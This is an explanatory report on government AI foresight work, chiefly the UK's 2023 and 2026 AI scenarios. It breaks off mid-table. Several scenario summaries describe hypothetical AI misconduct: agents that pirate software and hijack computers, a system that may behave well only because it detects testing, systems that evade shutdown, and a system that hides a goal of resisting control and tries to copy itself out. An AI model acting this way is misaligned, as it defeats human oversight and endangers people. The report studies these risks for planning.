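# Government foresight units and their AI capability scenarios

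## What is a government foresight unit, and what is a scenario?

A government foresight unit is a team inside or serving a government that studies possible long-term futures to help officials plan. Most are small. Their staff collect early signs of change (horizon scanning), interview experts, run workshops and write contrasting accounts of how the next five to twenty years could go. Several units have done this for artificial intelligence, asking how capable AI could become by 2030 or later and how that would affect jobs, security and public services.

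Some units sit close to the top of government. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, and its handbook, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, describes how its projects feed into long-term masterplans and policy reviews. The British team works under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Neither unit decides policy, because policy teams in departments control the budgets and draft the laws. A foresight unit can only give those teams ideas to consider.

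The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British manual for foresight work, contrasts foresight with statistical forecasting. A forecasting model projects past trends forward. Its users can vary an assumption such as economic growth, but the model's assumptions about how the system works stay fixed. The Singapore team accepts prediction where cause and effect are stable, as with passenger flows and electricity demand. For the rest, it uses the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can measure the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. Some forecasters would still put odds on AI's future. Safety-testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also differ from foresight units, since they mostly examine existing AI models, while foresight staff write about models nobody has built.

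Six governments or groups of governments matter here:

- The UK's Government Office for Science advises ministers on scientific evidence and has published two sets of AI scenarios.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, produces foresight and AI research for its member governments.
- The European Union spreads its foresight across several services, among them the Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament's research service.
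- The US National Intelligence Council, which serves the Director of National Intelligence, wrote a long-range public report called *Global Trends* about every four years.
- Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures does foresight for the whole of the country's public service.
- Policy Horizons Canada is the Canadian federal government's main foresight body.

### From Shell into government

WikiEducator's *A brief history* traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, who did foresight work for the US military at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell then made it a business tool. Harvard Business Review (2013) quotes Ted Newland, who started the work there, as remembering that he got the job with "no real indications of what was required of me". Newland first wrote a study of the year 2000, then worked with a colleague, Henk Alkema, on sets of alternative futures.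 By mid-1971 the two had sent senior executives their first oil-price scenarios. Pierre Wack, the planner people now associate with the method, joined them at about that time.

The Saïd Business School's *Pierre Wack Memorial Library* states that Wack's work helped alert Shell's directors to possible reasons for the oil price shocks of the 1970s. This is a more careful claim than the usual story, which is that Shell coped better than its rivals with the 1973 shock because its managers had already thought about such a world. Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world around the company rather than predict the date of a crisis.

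Much of the success story comes from Shell and its admirers, which is a reason for caution. Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell used scenarios strategically, to counter claims by oil-producing states and the Club of Rome (a group that warned of limits to growth) that oil was a limited resource. The scenarios instead pictured an oil market full of innovation. Scenarios can serve the interests of whoever pays for them, including a government that hopes AI will bring growth.

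The method spread to public bodies through people who had worked with Shell and through the company's own projects. Shell's (2013) history of its first forty years of scenarios includes chapters on post-apartheid South Africa, the United Nations' AIDS in Africa scenarios, and Singapore, whose government had adopted the method.

### One training programme, four futures

Suppose a labour department in 2026 is planning a ten-year programme to retrain payroll and accounts clerks. It has to choose what to teach people who will still be working in 2036, and it doesn't know how AI will affect their jobs.

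The department could ask for a forecast, which is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, and which someone can later score against events. "There is a 70% chance that employers will advertise fewer than half as many payroll posts in 2031 as in 2026" is a forecast, because someone can count the advertisements in 2031. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a real example. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, predicted the length of software task, measured in hours of human work, that the best AI would be able to finish about half the time by the end of the year. The median guess was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. By early March a new model already stood at about 12 hours, and Cotra could write that the forecast looked much too conservative without any dispute over what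 it had meant.

A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, written as part of a contrasting set and not as a prediction. The department might commission four. Its staff would first list the factors that could shape clerical work and sort them by importance and certainty. The ageing of the workforce is important but fairly predictable, so they can plan for it now. The effect of AI on clerks' jobs is important and highly uncertain. Factors like this are called critical uncertainties, and the staff would build the scenarios around them.

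Each critical uncertainty becomes an axis of uncertainty, a scale between two plausible extremes. Suppose the department picks two: how fast AI improves up to 2036, from slowly to very fast, and what employers do with it, from helping clerks to replacing them. Combining the extremes of the two axes gives four worlds. (More axes produce many more combinations, so planners use morphological analysis, which means listing the combinations and removing those whose parts don't fit together.) The AI progress axis also gives each world a capability trajectory, a description of how AI ability develops up to a given year, such as slowing, continuing or accelerating progress.

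The manual suggests setting scenarios at least five years ahead and generally ten to twenty. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, is set less than five years ahead, with only brief notes on 2040. AI has been developing fast enough to shorten the usual time span.

The British AI scenarios are also policy-off, meaning that their writers assume the government using them takes no new action. This allows the government to test policies against them. If the department's "clerks lose their jobs" scenario already included a good retraining programme, nobody could use it to find out whether the programme helps. But governments do act, so a policy-off scenario will probably never happen exactly as described, which makes it harder to compare with later events.

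Now the department can do some stress-testing: checking how a policy would perform in each scenario of the set. The British manual has groups sit inside one scenario each and judge every option robust, redundant or in need of modification. It also warns them not to bend the scenario to rescue a favourite option. The results might look like this:

| Option | Slow AI, helps clerks | Slow AI, replaces clerks | Fast AI, helps clerks | Fast AI, replaces clerks |
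| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed accounting-software course for ten years | Robust | Modify | Redundant | Redundant |
| Short courses, rewritten every two years | Robust | Modify | Robust | Redundant |
| Retraining for care and building work | Redundant | Robust | Modify | Robust |

No option works in every scenario. The fixed course does well only if little changes, which may have been the assumption behind it. A sensible department would start with the short courses, prepare the retraining as a contingency plan, and agree in advance on what would trigger the switch, such as a sharp fall in payroll vacancies. The verdicts in the table are the participants' judgements, and the Government Office for Science itself calls a single workshop of this kind "a rough and ready process".

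In backcasting, planners choose a preferred future and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Suppose the department wants, by 2036, nine in ten displaced clerks to find new work within a year of losing their jobs. Employers must then trust its certificates by perhaps 2032, colleges must have hired teachers by 2029, and the money must be in the 2027 budget. The planners then mark what the government controls wholly, partly or not at all. It controls the budget, has some control over whether employers trust the certificates, and has no control over the pace of AI research.

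### Frontier AI and the time horizon

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers keep many of these closed, so customers can use them only through a service whose price and terms the developer sets. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. The training department could use an open-weight model to run a tutoring program on the colleges' own machines for the full ten years. Fraudsters could also remove the model's safeguards, and no government could recall the copies.

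To place AI on a capability axis, scenario writers need some idea of how fast it is improving. One measure that the Government Office for Science uses is METR's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and one job of speeding up a trading program takes eight hours. AI models then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

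p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. So when t equals h, the chance is 50%, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over those six years it doubled about every seven months.

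The number is based on how long tasks take people. It is sometimes misread as how long an AI can work alone, but AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is also low for anyone who has to rely on the work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, which for o3 would mean something under half an hour.

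The measurements have also become less reliable at long time horizons. The 12-hour estimate that exceeded Cotra's expectations had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few very long tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

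For a department worried about clerks, the largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can mark the results. Clerks spend part of the day chasing a manager for a missing timesheet, or working out which of two contradictory emails about a pay rise is valid. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for this kind of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, so the weakness may not last. Context also matters. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI results matched the contractors' times. One of the measure's main authors wrote in a January note (METR, 2026) that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for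 software.

The November update added longer and more open-ended work. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the commentator Ramez Naam, compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's measure. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures. This is one writer's estimate, and it challenges the extrapolation more than METR's tests. The time horizon is still decent evidence that AI is improving quickly at checkable technical work, but it is weak evidence about when a payroll office will need fewer people.

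### How far a scenario can travel

Publishing a scenario changes nothing by itself. It can reach policy at four levels:

1. Officials read it. The training department's staff download the report or attend a briefing.
2. Someone cites it. The programme's business case mentions the scenarios in a footnote.
3. A team uses it in an exercise, such as the stress test above.
4. It changes a decision. The department drops the fixed course, and would otherwise have kept it.

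An outsider can find evidence of the first three in download counts, footnotes and workshop notes. Evidence for a changed decision is scarcer because it requires some record of what the department intended beforehand and why its plans changed. The Government Office for Science says that impact often consists of new ideas or "bad ideas avoided", and that proving afterwards that futures work was responsible "will be hard". It recommends involving decision-makers from the start, which probably helps, but also makes it harder to separate the scenarios' influence from that of everything else those people were hearing.

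Two of the manual's case studies show the difference between use in an exercise and use that leads to a decision. In one, the Environment Agency and the UK's environment department used four scenarios about wireless technology in a workshop on environmental monitoring. The case study mentions no decision that followed. In the other, the Mineral Products Association, a trade body, ran a backcasting exercise with senior and young industry leaders. The organisers say this led the association to identify new strategic priorities and publish a new charter. If so, the exercise did lead to a decision, but the decision was made by a trade association, not a government.

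## How did the UK build its first AI scenarios, and what did they say?

In November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries agreed a declaration on working together to manage the risks of AI. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed its first AI scenarios from evidence it collected in the months before the summit. It did most of the research between April and September 2023, when GPT-4 was one of the most capable models and AutoGPT, an early attempt at an AI that could pursue a goal by itself, often got stuck in a loop.

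The experts GO-Science consulted disagreed about when an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that performs at human level or better on most cognitive tasks) might arrive. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), GO-Science's paper for the summit, reports estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science also distrusted numerical forecasts of AI, arguing that forecasters often draw on a narrow pool of experts, have to make assumptions about the future, and can miss things like public acceptance or what people might achieve by combining several AI systems. Most of these complaints apply to scenarios too, since their writers also make assumptions and choose which experts to invite, but scenario writers don't have to combine conflicting estimates into a single number.

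### Three dates

The scenarios have three different dates attached to them, which are easy to mix up:

- On 25 October 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a discussion paper for the summit, DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023). GO-Science's paper on future risks was an annex to it, and told each of the five scenarios in a few hundred words.
- January 2024 is the date on the cover of the full report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024).
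- On 28 April 2025 DSIT added the full report to the same web page as another annex.

In the October paper, GO-Science promised twice to publish the full report "shortly", but it took 18 months. DSIT recorded the addition in a one-line note, and GO-Science mentions both years in its 2026 revision, but neither explains the delay. The general election and change of government in between may have contributed, but that is a guess.

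Until the full report was published in April 2025, outsiders could read the stories but had only a brief account of how GO-Science had arrived at them. By then the report had also aged, because each scenario lists "key turning points in 2025", such as a shortage of advanced chips or a collapse in AI investment, and almost a third of the year was over. GO-Science had warned in the text that parts of it might soon become dated, and that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly because of the summit.

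### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. It consulted more than 70 people from industry, universities and government for the two documents. In the full report, GO-Science thanks 29 outside experts by name. Six of them worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and most of the others worked at universities or research institutes. The DeepMind affiliations matter because GO-Science had warned in October that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what industry figures say about AI.

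The team first collected 27 uncertainties about AI from reading and workshops (its table lists 28). These included whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves, whether computing power would run short, and how much people would misuse the technology. The team then grouped them into five critical uncertainties.

It treated four other developments as nearly certain and assumed them in every scenario: frontier models would keep improving over the next few years, a handful of companies would stay at or close to the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and more online services would incorporate AI.

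Each critical uncertainty then became an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030:

| Critical uncertainty | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | AI improves gradually, answers requests under human oversight and can't improve itself | Early AGI acts without human input, sets its own goals, improves itself and can work in the physical world |
| Access | Big technology companies own most systems and control who uses them | Start-ups and open-source developers run many systems of their own |
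| Safety | Safety measures lag behind AI, and some critical systems already depend on it | Safety measures keep pace, and people can interpret how models work |
| Use | Businesses offer few attractive AI products, and the public is negative about AI | AI is part of many daily routines, and the public is positive about it |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources, their rules diverge and conflict increases | Countries share resources and align their rules |

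GO-Science calls these extremes "an unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to reach a manageable number of scenarios. Two ends on each of five axes give 32 combinations. To narrow these down, the team tested every outcome against every outcome on the other axes. This meant judging 40 pairings, four for each of the ten pairs of axes.

Striking out one pairing removes a lot. Suppose the experts decide that low capability can't go with high use, because few people would build their day around AI that barely works. This fixes two axes and leaves three free, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations contain the pairing, and 24 survive. Now suppose they also rule out open access together with high global cooperation, because governments would struggle to agree on controls for systems that anyone can copy. Eight combinations contain this pairing as well, but two of those eight have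 already gone, because they also combine low capability with high use. The number left is:

32 − 8 − 8 + 2 = 18

GO-Science narrowed the combinations to 13. It doesn't list the pairings it rejected, but it may have needed to reject only a few. If the experts in this example also reject high use with low safety, 15 combinations remain, and rejecting low safety with high cooperation leaves 13. All five published scenarios would remain after these four rejections, provided a middling score can count as either end of its axis. This is only one possible route to 13, but it shows that a few judgements about which pairings to reject can eliminate more than half of the combinations.

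The experts then voted on the 13, which helped the team settle on five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". GO-Science doesn't publish the shortlist or the vote counts. It chose the five for contrast rather than likelihood. For example, experts in the workshops had thought low capability would go most naturally with open access and poor safety, since open-source developers would catch up with the big companies and misuse could still grow. But the one low-capability scenario GO-Science chose has tightly controlled access and good safety. The experts also linked high capability with poor safety, yet two of the three high-capability scenarios score well on safety.

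Contrast is a reasonable aim for a set of test cases, but it means the five scenarios can't be read as a sample of the likeliest futures. The set also lacks a scenario with high global cooperation. Half of the original 32 combinations had it, but none of the final five scores above 3 out of 5 for it.

### The five scenarios

For the final versions, GO-Science replaced the two extremes with a score from 1 to 5 on each axis. A 5 for access means AI is open to almost anyone, and a 5 for safety means it is relatively safe.

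| Axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | AI Disappoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, progress is steady until the late 2020s. Chip shortages hold back the big companies, while open-source developers learn to do more with less computing power. Then a group of these developers combines several narrow AI systems into highly capable agents. Given a task, the agents plan it, set sub-goals, teach themselves to use new software and search the internet for whatever they need. They also pirate software and hijack other people's computers if that helps them finish. The big companies catch up after a few weeks, but by then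 criminals and hostile states have the agents too. Cyberattacks hit public services, and by 2030 intelligence agencies know of terrorist groups developing bioweapons with AI. Scientists use the same agents to develop vaccines and new materials for storing energy.

AI Disrupts the Workforce is the scenario most relevant to the payroll clerks the imaginary labour department was trying to retrain. Data centres run short in 2025, and developers turn to narrower systems that need less computing power and do particular jobs very well. The important breakthrough is AI that can control robots and vehicles. By 2030 AI is replacing workers in IT, accounting, taxis and freight, and total employment falls. The scenario gets a 5 for safety because the systems mostly do what their operators expect, although some firms use them to make decisions without checking properly for bias. People protest over job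 losses. GO-Science concluded that technically safe AI can still do serious economic harm, and that policymakers shouldn't concentrate only on the most general systems.

The AI "Wild West" scenario assumes more modest abilities. AI can make long, high-quality videos, clone voices accurately, and write text that nobody can identify as machine-made. Many companies and countries produce such systems, including authoritarian states. Some British people and businesses use those states' systems because they are good and cheap. The harm comes from the volume of fraud, identity theft and espionage. Some programmers lose their jobs, though new digital businesses partly make up for this.

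Advanced AI on a Knife Edge has the most ambitious assumptions. As 2030 approaches, a large company launches a service that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system remembers, reasons, and can work on one task for days or weeks. It completes almost any task without specific training, and there is convincing evidence that it might be able to improve itself rapidly. So far, living standards have risen, some employers have shortened the working week, and few jobs have disappeared overall. But evaluators can't tell whether the system generally behaves well or does so only because it has recognised that they are testing it. Some of the experts thought this scenario implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

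The scenario's safety score of 4 looks odd, because in its story the system has passed the agreed checks but the people who run those checks no longer trust them. The Government Office for Science seems to have reconsidered the score, since its 2026 revision gives this scenario's successor a 1.

In AI Disappoints, text generation improves but still contains factual errors, and AI struggles with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks. Semi-autonomous agents exist, but only organisations that have sorted out their data and IT systems can use them. An investment bust in 2025 bankrupts many start-ups, and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing. Most jobs barely change. GO-Science still identified problems for policymakers in this scenario, such as how to raise productivity if AI doesn't, and whether to preserve British AI skills through a slump in case progress resumes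 after 2030.

AI capability in the five scenarios ranges from that of a slightly better chatbot to something like AGI. GO-Science included superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds all humans at all cognitive tasks, only as one of ten "wildcards". It considered these events possible but unlikely by 2030 and suggested using them as shocks to test a plan. Another wildcard is a security breach that releases a leading company's most advanced models to anyone with enough resources to run them.

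### What members of the public thought

GO-Science also commissioned the research company Thinks to find out how ordinary people would react to these futures. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, supported the work. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each person attended two workshops.

In the first workshop, held in person, participants talked about what they already knew about AI and ranked safety, capability, use, and constraints on AI by importance. They then read summaries of the five scenarios, discussed how plausible each was, and revisited their ranking. In the second workshop, held online, they reviewed the researchers' findings so far, picked out the main risks and opportunities, and discussed who should do what about them.

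They wanted AI to be useful, but agreed that safety came first, with measures in place before its abilities grew. They worried most about unemployment, unfairly shared gains, crime, and people losing skills and social contact. The benefits they hoped for, above all in medicine, seemed less real to them. They held government and regulators responsible for keeping AI safe and protecting jobs, and didn't expect businesses to do either unprompted.

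Participants saw AI Disrupts the Workforce as inevitable, although they wondered how an economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. They found Unpredictable Advanced AI largely plausible, and some thought it was already starting. They had mixed opinions about Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. They liked AI Disappoints best, and one of them said "the others were more gloomy."

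Thirty-two people are too few to show what share of the British public holds a view, and GO-Science acknowledges that it ran the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked. The participants' reasons are probably more useful than their ranking, because two workshops gave them time to get past their first reactions. The materials pushed them towards worry. Thinks told them throughout that the scenarios focused on risks by design, but that didn't make up for the positive outcomes the scenarios left out. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the materials can't account for all of their worry.

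Participants preferred AI Disappoints, but all five futures they were choosing among had serious problems, and this one had the mildest. They also said they didn't want AI to be too weak to bring meaningful benefits. Thinks never offered them a future in which capable AI worked out well, so their choice is poor evidence that people would prefer disappointing AI to such a future.

### Should the scenarios have left out policy and good outcomes?

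GO-Science made two unusual choices. It wrote the scenarios as "policy-off", meaning that the UK government takes no new action in them, and it deliberately left out any scenario that was mostly benign.

Policy-off scenarios make it easier to see what a policy would change, as with the clerks' retraining programme. They can also serve many departments at once, since none of them has to accept another's preferred policy as part of the background. For some of the axes, leaving policy out makes little difference, because a British minister can't do much about how fast American companies improve their models or how many chips Taiwan exports.

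Assuming no new government policy is a serious problem for other axes. How many people in the UK use AI, who has the skills for it and what happens to those who lose their jobs all depend heavily on British policy. AI Disrupts the Workforce describes falling employment, rising poverty, protests and strikes, yet assumes the government introduces no new policy in response. One of GO-Science's stated principles was that scenarios should be plausible, but it concedes in its own report that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030.

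GO-Science didn't keep policy out of the scenarios completely, either. The AGI-like system in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge has already cleared "agreed checks and guardrails", and elsewhere in the report GO-Science says that government and leading AI companies agreed such checks. A team proposing safety checks for frontier AI would find some version of them already in the scenario, which policy-off writing should prevent.

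The choice seems right for stress-testing but for almost nothing else. Readers who treat the five scenarios as a forecast for Britain will be too pessimistic about what governments do under pressure. GO-Science could have reduced this problem by including policies ministers had already announced and leaving out only new ones.

It excluded a benign scenario because of the policy-off rule. Most of the experts it consulted believed that a good outcome would require government intervention, and the rule did not allow scenarios to include policies. The argument is coherent, but it depends on those experts being right. AI could also go fairly well without new British policy if safety turned out to be easier than people feared, or if other governments took the necessary action.

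The stronger objection is that the five scenarios can't show when a policy is too cautious. If a department proposed a long approval process for medical AI, the proposal would have a decent chance of looking sensible in all five, because each includes some harm the process might prevent. Its main weakness would show in a scenario where the AI was safe all along and patients waited years for nothing. Without such a scenario, stress-testing will tend to favour caution. GO-Science's "low regret" recommendations, which were to reduce bias, teach AI skills and build international cooperation, went through the same one-sided test, though few people would be likely to regret teaching AI skills.

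As a partial remedy, GO-Science's full report includes a "vision of a positive AI future", with higher productivity, personalised teaching, medical advances and more free time, and suggests that policymakers use it for backcasting. But the vision has no scores, turning points or account of how events lead there, so it is much harder to test a policy against it than against the scenarios. In its 2026 revision, GO-Science kept the policy-off rule but added a more favourable scenario to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities".

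## What do the UK's 2026 scenarios say?

The revised edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, came out on 15 June 2026. The Government Office for Science produced it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in the workshops, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, and 16 outside experts reviewed or advised on the work. Only one of the 16, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, works for a leading AI developer. In 2023, six of the 29 named experts came from Google DeepMind.

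The team wants departments to treat the scenarios as a shared starting point so that, for example, the Treasury and the Home Office don't unknowingly plan for different futures. It groups the five scenarios by how fast AI improves and deliberately assigns them no probabilities.

### Three trajectories for AI capability

The Government Office for Science describes three trajectories for AI capabilities up to 2030, in which progress slows, continues on current trends or takes off. They cover the most capable general-purpose systems, which may be well ahead of the cheaper ones that most people use.

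| By 2030 | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with people | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Length of task, in skilled human time | Days, in fields where a computer can check the answer | A month or longer | Any length |
| Errors | People still have to step in from time to time | Rare enough that people trust it | Exceptionally rare |
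| Learning on the job | Basic, and it retains new skills poorly | Improves through stored knowledge and regular retraining | Continuous |
| Research on AI itself | AI speeds it up | AI does a large part of it, with diminishing returns | AI does it, and progress accelerates |
| Robots | Repetitive jobs in factories | Some work around people, mostly in industry | Complex tasks in changing surroundings |

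In the slow trajectory, developers run short of computing power, existing model designs reach their limits, and good data is scarce for many kinds of specialised work. Even so, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. It handles well-defined errands about as well as a competent human assistant and contributes to drug discovery. But it produces few original ideas and does poorly on open-ended tasks. Skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation, building relationships and decisions that depend on values.

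In the middle trajectory, developers improve AI without needing a new kind of system. They keep scaling up existing designs, make their algorithms more efficient and improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. AI can then do most of what a remote worker does, including emailing colleagues, keeping a consistent identity and maintaining a working relationship over time, while people set the general direction. It also supplies some of the important ideas behind advances in biotechnology, materials and energy. Shortages of computing power and high-quality data keep it from improving faster.

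Progress speeds up sharply if AI automates AI research, so that each generation of systems helps to build a better one. Scientists then get decades' worth of breakthroughs in a few years, including hundreds of new drugs, although clinical trials still cause delays. So many AI agents work together, and so quickly, that people can't directly supervise them.

The middle trajectory roughly meets the definition of AGI in the report's glossary, although the team avoids the label and advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on it. In 2023, GO-Science gave an early form of AGI its highest capability score. Three years later, the team thinks current trends lead to something similar.

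How fast those trends are moving depends on which of the report's figures one uses. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It also says that the horizon doubles about every seven months. But going from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, in 23 months:

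23 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 3 months per doubling

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. From a horizon of 12 hours, AI would reach month-long software tasks in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and in early 2027 if it doubled every three. The middle trajectory, which gets there "by 2030", looks slow at either rate. The slow trajectory looks slower still, because in both scenarios that use it, progress does not slow until 2028, yet AI only manages tasks of a few days.

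The numbers fit the slow trajectory better at a higher standard of reliability. Horizons at 80% success have been four to six times shorter than at 50%, so the 12-hour horizon would be two or three hours at 80%. Doubling every seven months until the end of 2028 would bring that to between 7 and 11 working days, close to what the slow trajectory describes. The team also stresses that it drew on many kinds of evidence and didn't simply extend METR's trend. Ordinary office work is messier than the tasks in METR's tests, which is another reason to assume slower progress.

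The team reports that the performance of leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020, and that "in line with this trend" they could be up to 20 times more powerful by 2028. But doubling every ten months from mid-2026 would make them only about eight times more powerful by the end of 2028. Developers may also run out of public human-written text before 2030, though they might make up for it with AI-generated data and training by trial and error.

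### The five scenarios

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on six critical uncertainties. These are the scores in the headings of the narratives:

| Axis | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
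| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A high score doesn't always describe a good outcome. A 5 for labour displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers and creates few new jobs. Even a 5 for global cooperation describes only modest cooperation, in which countries still compete and build military AI but agree on shared standards for governing it.

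**Slow Burn** is the mildest of the five. In 2028 a market correction cuts credit and business investment, and many start-ups collapse, though the UK avoids a recession. Developers then focus on turning existing models into products and compete on price, which favours China because of its energy supply and factories. Many people and businesses use AI, but they limit what it can do on its own because of legal liability, unreliable results and public hostility. AI agents sometimes unexpectedly delete emails or documents. Cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks.

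Job losses in Slow Burn are mostly confined to junior and routine roles, and accountancy is among the worst-affected sectors. The imaginary labour department's payroll clerks would therefore be at some risk even in the least disruptive scenario. In the longer run, AI's economic effect might be as modest as that of computers in the 1990s. The team also warns that a slow decade could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

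In **Open Frontier**, AI has the same abilities but far more people control it. Conflict disrupts the supply of chips, so businesses turn to open-weight models, which need less computing power and have nearly caught up with closed ones. Firms can adapt these models cheaply, and countries like the UK depend less on American companies. Outside the US and Europe, most users run Chinese systems. Criminals and hostile states launch cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators also lose control of some AI systems, which gather resources, coordinate huge numbers of copies and evade shutdown. These harms occur at the lowest capability score, which suggests that slower progress alone may not keep AI safe.

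**Augmented Growth** is the favourable scenario that the 2023 set lacked. Dangerous incidents have pushed developers and governments into serious safety work, and allied countries have agreed standards for the most capable systems, though they can't be sure that everyone complies. AI improves healthcare and other public services, and economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s. The economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, which would be a boom by recent British standards but is only about 2.9% a year. Some workers lose skills and can't do their jobs when the AI fails.

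Augmented Growth makes departments more likely to notice when a policy is too cautious. For instance, a long approval process for medical AI would delay treatments that patients in this scenario already receive. But caution has also already worked in this scenario, because safety work followed the accidents and people still supervise most tasks. The scenario might therefore make a cautious policy look better than it should.

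The scenario also stretches the policy-off rule, which is supposed to exclude new action by the British government. The countries that agree the standards include the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, so the British government has presumably signed up to them. Transforming public services would presumably also require new action, since the government runs many of them.

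In **Transformation Economy**, two American companies develop the AI systems that most people rely on, and open-weight models are about 18 months behind. AI can do most remote work from 2029, and an AI replacement costs much less than a human employee. Firms automate quickly, unemployment rises to recession levels, and entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors. Companies that act as go-betweens, such as some brokers, go out of business. There are large protests, and AI becomes the decisive issue in politics. By 2040 the UK could have a small class of asset owners and highly productive workers, while most other people have insecure, low-paid jobs.

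**Take-Off** combines the most capable AI with the worst security. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which gets the best systems first. The other Five Eyes countries get limited access some months later, and the public waits longer. The leading system accidentally acquired a goal of resisting human control during training, and it hides this skilfully. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss the concern because they fear falling behind China. The system already controls critical infrastructure, and people approve its recommendations without really understanding them. The Government Office for Science says that, in the most extreme case, it could threaten human existence.

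### How the same AI saves jobs or destroys them

The descriptions of AI's abilities in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are almost word for word the same. Employment stays stable in one, and in the other the UK has mass unemployment. The Government Office for Science explains the difference through a set of economic assumptions:

| Scenario | Pace of adoption | Businesses that have adopted AI | Effect on growth |
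| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Like electricity in the early 20th century | A small proportion | Modest gain |
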